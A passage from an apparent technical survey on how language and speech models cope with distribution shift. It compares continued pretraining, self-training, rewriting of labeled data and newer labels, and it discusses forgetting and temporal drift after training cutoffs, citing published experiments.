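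| Fine-tune the generator on the original data, with and without the generated examples | The generated examples add little | They add about as much as they do for other models |
| Replace the generator with one that had less pretraining, and keep the other steps | The gain shrinks | The gain stays about the same |

The main results of all three studies leave out the most direct of these, using the generator as the classifier. DISCO's student should also be compared with its teacher, DeBERTa, a strong inference model that developers could have used instead. GPT-3 might do well as a classifier, since text-davinci-003, the successor to the model that wrote DISCO's edits, outscored fine-tuned models on most of the OOD sets in BOSS.

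Stacey and colleagues came closest to the second comparison, because they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini partly on examples it had written. Fine-tuning on SNLI alone lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on their standard OOD sets, and adding the simple generated examples brought it back to little more than its original level, so these examples mostly preserved what the model could already do. Fine-tuning on SNLI alone raised Gemini's accuracy, and adding examples Gemini had written raised it by about two more points. Ng and colleagues found a gain of similar size on MNLI when RoBERTa replaced words in its own training data. These gains are much smaller than the average of 11 points in WANLI, where the generator and classifier were different models and people labeled the examples.

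Even if most of the gain came from pretraining, generated data could still save money by training a smaller model. DISCO's student has 355 million parameters, and a company that must label millions of tweets a day may prefer it to a far larger model because it is cheaper to run. The company should still test the generator on its own tweets first, which takes an afternoon and shows how much accuracy it would lose by using the smaller model. This test matters more with current generators than it did with GPT-3, since a model that writes better training examples is usually also better at the task itself.

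## Continued pretraining on the target domain compared with augmented labeled data

Developers who know a model's target domain can often collect unlabeled text from it. The company with the film-review classifier can gather millions of tweets about its products, but it has no sentiment labels for them. It can use these tweets in two ways.

In continued pretraining, the company trains the model further on its original task, predicting hidden or upcoming words, but uses tweets as the text. It then fine-tunes the model on whatever labeled examples it has. In labeled augmentation, the company skips this extra pretraining and produces more labeled examples that resemble tweets. It can rewrite labeled film reviews to read like tweets, or use an existing classifier to label real tweets, a method called self-training.

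| Method | Text from the target domain | Labels | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on the domain | A large unlabeled collection | Any available, for fine-tuning | High, but one adapted model serves many tasks |
| Continued pretraining on the task's own texts | Only the task's training texts, unlabeled | Any available, for fine-tuning | Low, repeated for each task |
| Rewriting labeled examples | Unlabeled text, to train the rewriter | A small set from another domain | Moderate |
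| Self-training | Unlabeled text, often in quantity | Enough to train a reliable first classifier | Several rounds of training |

### Adapting to a domain and to a task

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) tested two kinds of continued pretraining on RoBERTa Base in *Don't Stop Pretraining*. In domain-adaptive pretraining, they trained the model further on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news articles or Amazon reviews, using 2 to 8 billion tokens per domain. In task-adaptive pretraining, they used only the training texts of one task, without the labels, and went through them 100 times, hiding different words each time.

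Before training, Gururangan and colleagues estimated how far each domain was from RoBERTa's original pretraining text. They listed the 10,000 most frequent words in a sample of each, excluding very common words such as "the", and counted how many words the lists shared. News and reviews overlapped strongly with the pretraining text, and the two kinds of scientific paper overlapped much less, so the researchers expected the scientific tasks to gain most from continued pretraining.

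They then fine-tuned and tested the models on two classification tasks in each domain. The table gives F1 scores. The last column shows a control in which they continued pretraining on a deliberately irrelevant domain.

| Task | Labeled examples | RoBERTa | Domain text added | Task text added | Both added | Irrelevant domain added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical: relations between chemicals and proteins (ChemProt) | 4,169 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
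| Biomedical: roles of sentences in abstracts (RCT) | about 180,000 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
| Computer science: purpose of a citation (ACL-ARC) | 1,688 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 | 66.4 |
| Computer science: relations between terms (SciERC) | 3,219 | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| News: extreme partisanship | 515 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 76.4 |
| News: topic | 115,000 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 93.5 |
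| Reviews: helpfulness | 115,251 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 65.1 |
| Reviews: film sentiment (IMDb) | 20,000 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 94.1 |

Domain text raised the four scientific scores by an average of 4.7 points and the other four by 0.9, consistent with the vocabulary comparison. Most of the difference comes from ACL-ARC, whose test set has only 139 examples. Without it, the average scientific gain is 2.1 points. The partisanship test has 65 articles, so one article is worth about 1.5 points and the differences in that row mean little.

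RoBERTa's error in predicting hidden words is another measure of a domain's distance from the model's pretraining data, and it ranks the domains differently. The error was highest on Amazon reviews, so by this measure they are the least familiar domain. Yet the two review tasks gained little from continued pretraining on reviews. Reviews may be harder to predict however much of them a model has read.

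In the control, continued pretraining on an irrelevant domain usually left the model slightly worse than RoBERTa, so the choice of text matters. But on the two computer science tasks, extra pretraining on news added 3.4 points for ACL-ARC and 1.9 for SciERC. About half of SciERC's gain from pretraining on computer science papers may therefore have little to do with their subject.

Task text is easy to obtain, but a model pretrained further on it does not transfer well to other tasks. A model pretrained further on RCT's sentences and then fine-tuned on ChemProt scored 80.4, below the 81.9 of a model with no extra pretraining, although both tasks use biomedical abstracts.

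On a version of RCT with only 500 labels, Gururangan and colleagues also found that a small amount of closely matched text helped about as much as two thousand times as much text from the same broad field. Continuing pretraining on the 500 labeled sentences took about a sixtieth as long as training on 47 gigabytes of biomedical papers, but it raised F1 only from 79.3 to 79.8, while the papers raised it to 82.5. For each training sentence, they then retrieved the 500 most similar sentences from a sample of the papers, and training on the resulting 24 megabytes raised F1 to 81.7. Training on about 180,000 unlabeled sentences from RCT's own source, 27 megabytes in all, raised it to 83.4.

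Both the labeled examples and the test examples in these experiments came from the target domain. By the definition used for most text experiments, every score in the table is an ID score, and the shift is between the original pretraining text and the task. The results would be relevant to a company that already has labeled tweets, but they don't show whether a model pretrained on millions of tweets can apply what it learns from labeled film reviews to tweets.

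### Unlabeled text when the labels come from elsewhere

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested something closer to that case in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. They added unlabeled examples to eight datasets from WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural distribution shifts. Two of the eight are text datasets. In CivilComments, a model decides whether an online comment is toxic and is scored by its accuracy on the demographic group it handles worst. In the Amazon dataset, a model predicts star ratings for reviewers who are absent from the labeled data and is scored by its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile of accuracy.

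The researchers continued pretraining on 1.6 million more comments for the first task and on about 270,000 reviews by the new reviewers for the second. They compared this with self-training and with a model given the true labels for the added text.

| Training | CivilComments, worst group | Amazon, 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled examples only | 66.6 | 54.2 |
| Continued pretraining on unlabeled text | 65.7 | 53.9 |
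| Self-training on unlabeled text | 66.9 | 52.3 |
| Added text with its true labels | 69.4 | 56.4 |

Neither use of the unlabeled text helped. Continued pretraining changed the scores by less than they varied between training runs. Sagawa and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results differ from those of Gururangan and colleagues. The first is that online comments and product reviews are closer to BERT's original pretraining text than scientific papers are. The second is that their own tests measure uneven accuracy within one kind of writing, while Gururangan and colleagues moved the model to a new kind.

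The second reason fits the rule of thumb from Cohen-Wang and colleagues that pretraining helps a model extrapolate but does not correct bias in its labeled data. The model errs on comments mentioning a religious group because of how such comments are labeled and how often they occur in training, not because the text is unfamiliar, and pretraining on more unlabeled comments does not change those labels. The last row also shows that the test had little room for improvement, since even true labels for all the added text gained only 2 to 3 points. These results are good evidence that continued pretraining does not even out performance across writers or groups in a familiar genre, but they provide little evidence about distant domains.

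### Rewriting labeled examples for another domain

The counterfactual examples described earlier change a text's label and keep everything else. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2022), in *DoCoGen*, reversed this. They change a text's domain and keep its label, so that a negative review of a kitchen knife becomes a negative review of a music player. The method has to decide which words belong to the old domain, and it scores each word w in two steps:

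affinity(w, D) = P(D | w) × (1 − H / ln N)

mask score = affinity(w, old domain) − affinity(w, new domain)

P(D | w) is the probability that a text containing w comes from domain D, and N is the number of domains. H is the entropy of those probabilities, which is zero if the word occurs in only one domain and ln N if it is equally common in all of them. Suppose there are four domains, and 97% of the texts containing "film" are DVD reviews, with 1% in each of the other three. The affinity of "film" is 0.85 for DVD reviews and 0.01 for airline reviews, so its mask score is the difference, 0.84. If "excellent" is equally common in all four domains, its score is 0. The method hides words that score above a threshold (0.08 in the example Calderon and colleagues give), so it would hide "film" and keep "excellent".

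A T5 model then fills the gaps. It learns to do this by restoring hidden words in unlabeled text, given a vector that represents the text's domain. To rewrite a review, the researchers supply the vector of a different domain. In one example, "The direction of this film is excellent" became "The service on this flight is excellent". A separate domain classifier discards rewrites that do not resemble the new domain.

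Calderon and colleagues tested the method on sentiment classification with only 100 labeled reviews from a single domain, and added up to 16 rewrites of each. In the table, known targets are domains for which the rewriter had unlabeled text. The unseen targets were book and restaurant reviews, which neither the rewriter nor the classifier had seen. All figures are average accuracies.

| Training data | Known target (12 domain pairs) | Unseen target (8 domain pairs) |
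|---|---|---|
| 100 labeled reviews | 78.8 | 80.5 |
| Plus random word edits (EDA) | 79.5 | 81.4 |
| Plus randomly masked and refilled words | 79.0 | 81.5 |
| Plus DoCoGen rewrites | 81.8 | 82.8 |
| Plus real labeled reviews from the target | 86.6 | 85.8 |

DoCoGen improved performance more than the general-purpose methods did, and it helped even on domains it had no text from. Seeing the same opinion about several kinds of product probably teaches the classifier to rely on words like "excellent", which keep their meaning across products. In a second task, identifying the purpose of messages in online help conversations, DoCoGen's rewrites raised average F1 on known targets from 71.6 to 75.4, while EDA lowered it to 69.2.

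Five people who judged 60 rewritten reviews assigned the intended label in 80% of cases, compared with 88% for the original reviews. The benefit of rewriting disappeared once the classifier had enough labeled data to exceed 85% accuracy without augmentation. The film-review classifier, trained on several thousand reviews, might already be past that point. In the last row of the table, real labeled target reviews helped far more than rewrites did, which suggests that the company would gain more by labeling some tweets.

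### Comparing and combining the two on one task

Calderon and colleagues also ran PERL, which pretrains BERT further on unlabeled target text and focuses on words that matter for the task and occur in both domains. PERL averaged 81.9% on the known targets, almost the same as DoCoGen's 81.8%, but the two results come from different base models, so they don't show which method is better. Combining PERL with DoCoGen's rewrites gave 82.6% and did better than PERL alone on 8 of the 12 domain pairs. The combination also varied less between runs. The small gain over PERL alone suggests that the two methods teach the model partly different things.

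*Rethinking Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models* (Shi, Tonolini and colleagues, 2023) compares task-adaptive pretraining and self-training more directly, using the same RoBERTa Base model and the same unlabeled text for both. It tests five forms of self-training, which use back-translation to vary the text. The table shows F1 scores for one of them, AdaMatch, with the smaller of the two label counts in the paper's main comparison. Every test set comes from the same source as the labeled examples.

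| Dataset | Labeled examples | Fine-tuning only | Task-adaptive pretraining | Self-training (AdaMatch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 20 | 83.3 | 86.9 | 94.4 |
| SST-2 | 40 | 74.7 | 82.6 | 42.6 |
| News topics | 40 | 84.6 | 84.0 | 82.7 |
| Amazon star ratings | 250 | 53.1 | 58.4 | 55.5 |
| Yahoo question topics | 500 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.0 |

Self-training can work very well. On IMDb, AdaMatch with 20 labeled reviews matched a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on all 23,000, which scored 93.9. But self-training can also fail badly, as it did on SST-2, where giving every sentence the same label would have scored about 33. When the first classifier mislabels many texts, the next one learns its mistakes. Task-adaptive pretraining avoids this problem because it doesn't use labels. In this table it trails self-training on IMDb, but it is never more than 0.6 points below plain fine-tuning. With only about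 four labeled reviews, self-training also fell far behind task-adaptive pretraining on IMDb.

Self-training also needs more unlabeled text. On the Yahoo questions with 500 labels, it took about 20,000 unlabeled texts to match ordinary fine-tuning. Task-adaptive pretraining on only 1,000 unlabeled texts raised F1 on the same dataset by 5.5%, averaged over different numbers of labels. Shi, Tonolini and colleagues report that self-training generally performed worse when the labeled or unlabeled text came from a different domain, while task-adaptive pretraining was more robust and sometimes benefited.

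Labeled augmentation works better than continued pretraining for search. *GPL* (Wang, Thakur and colleagues, 2021) adapted an existing search model to six specialized domains by generating a query for each document and having a second model score how well the two matched. This improved the model's ranking of its top ten results by up to 9.3 points on a 100-point scale. Only three of the six pretraining methods the paper tested helped, and adding the best one to GPL gained another 1.4 points on average. A search model has to learn which documents answer which queries, and unlabeled documents contain few examples of that.

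Self-training can also improve a model that has already had extensive general pretraining. *Self-training Improves Pre-training for Natural Language Understanding* (2020) retrieved web sentences similar to a task's examples, labeled them with a teacher model and trained on them. This raised RoBERTa Large's accuracy by 1.2% on average across six standard benchmarks, and by 3.5% with very few labels. These gains were on familiar test data, so they don't show that self-training helps under distribution shift.

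### Augmenting the text instead of the labels

Developers can also augment the text for continued pretraining. In labeled augmentation, a paraphrase that accidentally reverses a review's meaning gets the wrong label. In continued pretraining, the paraphrase needs no label because the model only has to predict its hidden words.

Lee, Kim and Kang (2021), in *Back-Translated Task-Adaptive Pretraining*, used this approach for tasks with little text:

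1. Continue pretraining on the task's own texts.
2. Back-translate each sentence through German 20 times, choosing words partly at random so that the versions differ.
3. Continue pretraining on these paraphrases.
4. Fine-tune on the original labeled examples.

The experiments combined paraphrases with task-adaptive pretraining for BERT and RoBERTa on small versions of six classification datasets. Over the twelve combinations of model and dataset, the paraphrases added an average of 0.65 points to task-adaptive pretraining, but eight of the twelve gained 0.3 points or less. The largest gain was 3.2 points, for RoBERTa on Amazon reviews. On IMDb, other kinds of augmentation did not help. Continued pretraining on text altered with EDA gave 92.7%, compared with 93.0% before that extra step and 93.3% with back-translation.

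Lee and colleagues also altered test sentences with synonyms, swapped characters and back-translation, and found that their method was generally more robust to these changes than task-adaptive pretraining. Two of the five alterations used the same translation model that had produced the training paraphrases, so those two tests favor the method. Lee and colleagues did not test a change of domain or genre.

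Paraphrasing works less well when a model has to learn new facts. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to teach the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 the contents of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. Earlier projects that adapted large models to medicine, law or programming had used at least 10,000 times as much text. After they continued pretraining directly on the 265 documents, the model answered questions about them less accurately than before. They suspect that training heavily on so little text damaged the model's general English, and that training on only one wording of each fact taught it little.

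EntiGraph is a method for generating new text about a set of documents. GPT-4 first lists the people, places and ideas in a document. Then, given the document, it writes passages about how each pair or group of three is related. This produced 455 million tokens. The researchers continued pretraining a model on these passages, mixed with general web text, and then tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions without showing it the documents.

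| Model and access to the documents | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, no documents | 39.5 |
| GPT-4, no documents | 51.3 |
| Llama 3 after EntiGraph, no documents | 56.2 |
| Llama 3, searching the documents | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 after EntiGraph, searching the documents | 62.6 |

Accuracy grew steadily with each doubling of the generated text, while simple paraphrases of the documents gave much smaller gains. The trained model also beat GPT-4 when GPT-4 answered without the documents, so it learned from the documents and not only from the prior knowledge of GPT-4, which wrote the passages.

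Yang and colleagues explain with a simplified model how rewriting can help without adding facts. A document may connect A with B and B with C but never mention A and C together. A model trained on the document learns the two stated links, and a generated passage about A and C supplies the third. They predict accuracy after t generated passages as

accuracy(t) ≈ p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k) × (1 − a(k))^t)

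Here p is the share of links that the documents state, and C depends on how many other pairs a chain of stated links connects. The sum runs over groups of links because some missing links are easier to fill than others. In each group k, μ(k) is the share of links in the group and a(k) is the rate at which passages fill them. The formula closely fits the measured growth. It also implies a ceiling of p + C, because generated text cannot teach links that do not follow from the documents.

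Search remains the simpler choice for a company with a small private collection of documents. Searching the documents raised Llama 3's accuracy by 20.9 points, and EntiGraph without search raised it by 16.7. Adding EntiGraph to search raised it by only another 2.2 points.

### What large models lose

Continued pretraining changes weights that a model also uses for other tasks, so it can reduce general ability, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. *EvoLM* (2025) measured this in a model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 160 billion tokens. General scores gradually fell as the model was trained further on up to 50 billion tokens of specialized text. Scores in the specialized domain stopped rising after about 32 billion tokens, so training beyond that point reduced general ability without improving specialized performance.

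Forgetting is milder in released models. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models specialized for programming and mathematics with the general models they came from. It found little to moderate forgetting, with more in the mathematics models and less in larger models. The specialized training rarely improved performance outside its own domain.

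*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) found no catastrophic forgetting in models adapted to clinical text. Several models improved slightly on German tests of general knowledge, school science, arithmetic and everyday reasoning. This may be because the training gave them more practice in German, in which case the result would not carry over to an English model trained on English medical text.

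The usual defense against forgetting is replay, which mixes some general text into the specialized text, as Yang and colleagues did. But *The Finetuner's Fallacy* found that models that saw the domain's data during their original pretraining kept an advantage over models that saw it only later, no matter how much general text the researchers replayed. Only developers who pretrain their own models can include that data from the start.

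How much forgetting matters depends on how the model will be used. A classifier that only labels tweets can lose its arithmetic ability without harm to its task, but an assistant that answers questions about medical records still has to follow instructions, write clearly and understand patients who use everyday language. Developers should therefore run general tests as well as domain tests before deploying such an assistant.

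### Which to choose

Continued pretraining is the better choice when the target text is plentiful and differs greatly from the original pretraining text, as scientific papers did from RoBERTa's. It makes most sense for an organization with several tasks in one domain, since each new task then needs only a round of fine-tuning. If the original pretraining text already covers the vocabulary, a small collection of closely matched text will probably work nearly as well with far less computation.

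Rewriting labeled examples suits a developer who has around a hundred labels from outside the target domain, particularly if the target domain is uncertain. Unlike continued pretraining, it also works with closed models such as GPT-4o-mini. Self-training suits the same developer only when the first classifier is already fairly accurate on the target text, and checking that requires some labeled target examples.

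The company with the tweets should label a few hundred of them before choosing a method. It could use those labels to check whether most of the model's errors come from unfamiliar slang or from misleading cues in the film reviews, and then use the labeled tweets as training data.

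## Language that changes after the training data was collected

The tweets that the company labels will slowly go out of date. If it uses the classifier for three years, the classifier will have to handle tweets about products, public figures and events that nobody had heard of when the annotators labeled the data.

A classifier can do worse on newer text because its pretraining text or its labeled examples are out of date. Pretraining text older than the tweets being classified lacks some of their words, and older labeled examples may teach the model a relation between words and labels that no longer holds. For example, if reviewers loved a phone in 2024 and its maker recalled it in 2026, a classifier fine-tuned on the 2024 reviews may still treat the phone's name as a sign of praise, however recent its pretraining text is. Longpre and colleagues found that old labels usually reduce a model's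 performance far more than old pretraining text does.

Generic augmentation helps with neither problem, because it only rewrites old text. The thesauruses and models it uses can predate the new words. A thousand rewritten copies of reviews from 2018 will not mention COVID-19. The copies also keep their original labels, so they repeat the old link between the phone and praise. A recently pretrained language model could write examples about recent events, but the new information would then come from its pretraining.

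### Which words become harder to predict

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of old pretraining text by training language models with 287 million parameters on news articles and scientific abstracts. One model's training text ended in September 2017. A control model was trained on the same amount of text, but some of it came from 2018 and 2019, the same period as the test articles.

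They compared the models by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per word. A model with a perplexity of 22 is about as uncertain as it would be if 22 words were equally likely.

| Text | Control | Training text ends in 2017 | Increase | Share of the control's training text from 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, smaller collection | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| News, larger collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
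| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

These are averages over two years, and the older model's disadvantage grew as the test articles became more recent. Its perplexity rose fastest on proper nouns and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. Common nouns contributed most to the overall decline in performance because they are frequent.

Lazaridou and colleagues also identified 287 emerging words, such as "Novichok", which were common in the test articles but rare or absent in the training text. The older model's perplexity on these words was 110, about five times its average. The first time such a word appeared in an article, perplexity was 695. The second time, it was 76 if the first use was still within the text the model could look back on, and 2,719 if it was not. A model can therefore predict a new word fairly well when the word has already appeared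 in the text it can see.

Increasing the model's size to 448 million parameters lowered perplexity by 5.5%, but perplexity worsened over time at about the same rate, and by late 2019 the smaller control model performed better. The increase in size was small by current standards, so this result is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found the same pattern in newer web text. For each of three web collections, the longest of which covers 2013 to 2025, they pretrained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year. They measured the cost of a mismatch as

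excess loss = loss of the model from year s on text from year t − loss of the model from year t on that text

The excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between the training text and the test text, and it was greater when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older. Some of the change came from the crawler rather than from language, since Common Crawl, the source of all three collections, began covering more websites in 2017.

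### What old labels cost

A language model can get worse at predicting words without getting worse at classification. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) measured how a time gap between labeled training data and test data affects performance on eight tasks. They fixed a test set from one period, fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on equal amounts of labeled data from different periods, and fitted a line to the drop in score as the gap grew.

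F1 fell by an average of 7.72 points per year for guessing a politician's party from a tweet and 5.46 for naming the newspaper that published an article, but only 0.96 for classifying names in tweets and 0.26 for predicting the star rating of a Yelp review. The drop on the party task is partly due to a change in who was tweeting. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the ratio had reversed by 2020, so a classifier trained on the 2015 tweets would predict "Republican" too often on tweets from 2020.

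Luu and colleagues then tried continued pretraining on text from either the oldest or the newest period. The table gives F1 on 2020 tweets for the party task and on 2010–2016 papers for a task that classifies scientific terms.

| Task and date of the labels | GPT-2 as released | Plus oldest text | Plus newest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party, labels from 2015 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.8 |
| Party, labels from 2020 | 78.0 | 76.9 | 78.3 |
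| Scientific terms, labels from 1980–1999 | 57.2 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| Scientific terms, labels from 2010–2016 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 76.0 |

On the party task, new labels added almost 30 points, while new unlabeled tweets added 2.4. On scientific terms, continued pretraining helped substantially, but papers from before 2000 worked nearly as well as recent ones, so the gain came mostly from the text being scientific, not from its being recent.

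### Why two studies seem to disagree

Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, reached a more reassuring conclusion, that pretrained models do not necessarily get worse with time. They distinguished two easily confused questions, whether a fixed model scores lower on later test sets and whether a model trained on newer labels beats one trained on older labels on the same test set.

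Models often did not get worse on later data. RoBERTa trained on tweets from 2014 scored 67.5 at finding names in tweets from 2015 and 77.8 on tweets from 2019. But every RoBERTa model, regardless of the year its labeled training tweets came from, scored about 10 points higher on the 2019 tweets than on the 2018 ones, so the later test was probably easier. Differences in test difficulty also complicate the generalization gap.

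Luu and colleagues avoided it by fixing the test set, so they answered the second question, and on that question the two studies agree. Each cell in the table below gives F1 on the newest test period, first with the oldest labels and then with the newest labels from before the test. The model without pretraining and the GloVe model are both LSTMs.

| Task | No pretraining | GloVe vectors | RoBERTa |
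|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets, 2014–2019 | 10.1 → 23.9 | 54.1 → 63.0 | 77.8 → 80.0 |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews, 2001–2018 | 37.7 → 59.7 | 42.8 → 64.7 | 73.9 → 78.9 |
| Subject of *New York Times* articles, 1987–2004 | 48.0 → 68.6 | 68.4 → 78.1 | 78.2 → 86.6 |
| Restoring capital letters, 1987–2004 | 86.0 → 88.2 | 93.0 → 94.6 | 94.4 → 95.6 |

Newer labels helped in every case. RoBERTa gained 5.0 points on Amazon reviews from labels about 12 years newer, or roughly 0.4 points a year, close to the loss Luu and colleagues found on Yelp. The remaining difference comes mostly from the choice of tasks, since the mix of labels in Agarwal and Nenkova's tasks never changed as sharply as it did among politicians' tweets.

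Pretraining also reduced the performance lost by training on old labels, most clearly for recognizing names and classifying sentiment. For classifying articles by subject, however, RoBERTa's gain from new labels was no smaller than the GloVe model's on a logit scale (0.59 against 0.50). Larger models generally gained less from new labels. For recognizing names in tweets, the average gain from retraining was 3.5 points for a distilled BERT and 1.1 for BERT Large.

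RoBERTa's advantage may depend on its recent pretraining text, which ran to 2019 and so overlapped with every test period. Agarwal and Nenkova doubt that the overlap matters, because GloVe and ELMo did not get worse on reviews written after their pretraining text ended. But those models are much weaker than RoBERTa, and Agarwal and Nenkova did not pretrain the same model on text from different dates.

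### Better word prediction without better classification

The clearest test of newer pretraining text is *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification* (Röttger and Pierrehumbert, 2021), which used comments from the social media site Reddit. Röttger and Pierrehumbert made 36 models by continuing BERT's pretraining, each on a million news comments from a different month. They trained a control model on a million comments spread over all 36 months. The models then had to identify which of five political forums a comment came from, so guessing would score about 20 out of 100.

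Each month's model was the best of the 36 at predicting hidden words in that month's political comments, with a perplexity 1.03% below the control's on average. Proper nouns made up 4.8% of the hidden words and accounted for 37% of the improvement. The biggest gains were on names in the news, such as "Kavanaugh" in October 2018, when the US Senate confirmed him to the Supreme Court.

Newer unlabeled text did not measurably improve classification. With 20,000 labeled comments from all months, F1 was 43.8 for both the month-matched models and the control. Using labeled comments from the test month instead raised F1 by about two points, to 46.1 for the month-matched models and 46.0 for the control.

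The reason is that all five forums discussed the same news. When President Trump fired his secretary of state in March 2018, a user of one forum expressed sympathy for the secretary and a user of another insulted him. A classifier can learn little about the forum from the secretary's name. It could learn more from the attitude towards him, but comments from general news forums do not show that attitude. Of the names that improved most, 66% appeared in more than one political forum in the same month, and those that appeared in only one were very rare. Röttger and Pierrehumbert expect newer text to help more when an event matters to only one class, such as regional news for a classifier of regional websites.

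The control also had some comments from every test month. The experiment shows that concentrating on one month adds little, but it does not test a model whose pretraining text ends years before the comments.

### Large models after their training cutoff

Large models often answer questions without fine-tuning, so old labels are not an issue, but their training cutoff (the date on which their pretraining text ends) is. The loss of accuracy is clearest for facts. *TiEBe* (2025) tested models' recall of notable world events and found that accuracy was stable for events from 2015 to 2022 but dropped markedly for events from 2023 to 2025. Most models also refused more often to answer questions about the later events.

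Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated 31,510 questions from daily news published between 2020 and 2024. The table gives accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Stated cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 56.4 | 51.6 |
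| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | March 2023 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 50.7 | 47.9 | 47.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 44.4 | 41.5 | 43.1 |

GPT-4's accuracy fell by an average of 4% a year before its cutoff and 19% a year after it. Questions about events after the cutoff require the model to predict the future, so some loss is unavoidable. But all the models did worse on news from after September 2021, including those with much later cutoffs. Dai and colleagues suggest this is because pretraining collections contain more text from before that date. The later questions may also be harder, and there was no copy of GPT-4 with newer pretraining text to use as a control.

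Some question formats can hide the decline. *Test of Time* (2025) found no drop after the cutoff on questions that a language model had written from scientific papers, but a visible drop on questions that asked models to fill in a phrase missing from an abstract. The cutoff is also uncertain. For Claude Sonnet 4, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists a cutoff of January 2025 from the developer and April 2024 from the model's own output, while its own test detected changes at February 2023 and December 2024.

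Models can even score higher on newer test data. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in 2026, on dated benchmarks. Accuracy rose with the date of the data on questions about news from 2007 to 2020, but fell on predicting the citations of scientific papers from 2012 to 2025.

### Current documents, newer text and new labels

The natural remedy for missing facts is to retrieve current documents and put them in the prompt. Dai and colleagues gave models five relevant news articles from before each event. This generally raised accuracy when the articles were recent, but Llama 3 sometimes became less accurate when given articles older than its training cutoff. When the models received the article a question came from, accuracy approached 90%.

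Most models' scores still declined over the years, even with the source article. Dai and colleagues blame outdated internal representations and conclude that models need continuous pretraining. Their evidence for this is thin because the questions changed every year. Lazaridou and colleagues ran a controlled version of the test, in which models pretrained on news up to the end of 2008 or 2009 answered questions about 2009 articles with the article provided. Both scored 0.47 F1. On questions about who held which government office, with no article provided, accuracy fell substantially as the pretraining text got older. The test with articles covered only one year of aging, but it suggests that retrieval removes most of the problem when the answer is in the document.

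Newer pretraining text helps models most with new words. Lazaridou and colleagues continued training their older model on test articles in date order, which cut perplexity on emerging words from 110 to 66 but overall news perplexity only from 22.45 to 22.17. The updates also made the model worse at older text. Thomas and colleagues found that models pretrained on only the last five years of web text usually predicted the next year's general web pages and biomedical papers better than models pretrained on web text from all years, but had no clear advantage on arXiv papers.

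If the relation between texts and labels has changed, the model needs new labels. Self-training on newer texts partly substitutes for them. In Agarwal and Nenkova's tests with RoBERTa, self-training raised F1 by an average of 1.4 points for sentiment and 1.0 for article subject. Retraining on human labels from the newer period raised it by an average of 2.5 and 5.8 points, respectively.

With a fixed labeling budget, it is better to label recent examples. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to identify the root causes of software vulnerabilities, using either examples from all earlier years or the same number from the latest year alone. Training on the latest year alone gave 2.63 points higher accuracy on the following year's vulnerabilities, averaged over the years and labeling budgets they tried. Recent data was also more useful for evaluation. Across 19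 models and 12 dated benchmarks, the latest year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years.

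## Speech recognizers trained on large, loosely labeled audio

Speech can shift in more ways than text. Suppose the company with the tweets also wants transcripts of its customers' phone calls. Callers mention new products, as the tweets do, but they also call from cars and kitchens, speak with many accents and break off mid-sentence. A recognizer trained on recordings of people reading aloud in quiet rooms has been trained on little speech like this.

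Most recognizers start from a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. Microphones and phone networks remove some frequencies, so the same word produces a different pattern. In a room, echoes blur each sound into the next, and they get louder relative to the voice as the speaker moves away from the microphone. Accents change vowels, and people in conversation run words together and talk over one another.

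The sampling rate of a recording can affect a recognizer's accuracy more than the words spoken. Narayanan, Misra and colleagues (2018), in *Toward domain-invariant speech recognition via large scale training*, trained a recognizer only on call-center audio, which has 8,000 samples per second. Its word error rate (WER) was 97.8% on dictation with 16,000 samples per second. When they reduced the same dictation to 8,000 samples per second, the WER fell to 24.1%.

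Acoustic augmentation adds noise or echo to training recordings, changes their speed or masks parts of the signal, but leaves the transcripts unchanged. The recognizer learns to produce the same words from many versions of a recording. Moderate changes to the sound almost never make the label wrong, while random word edits to text do so more often.

### Mixing recordings from many sources

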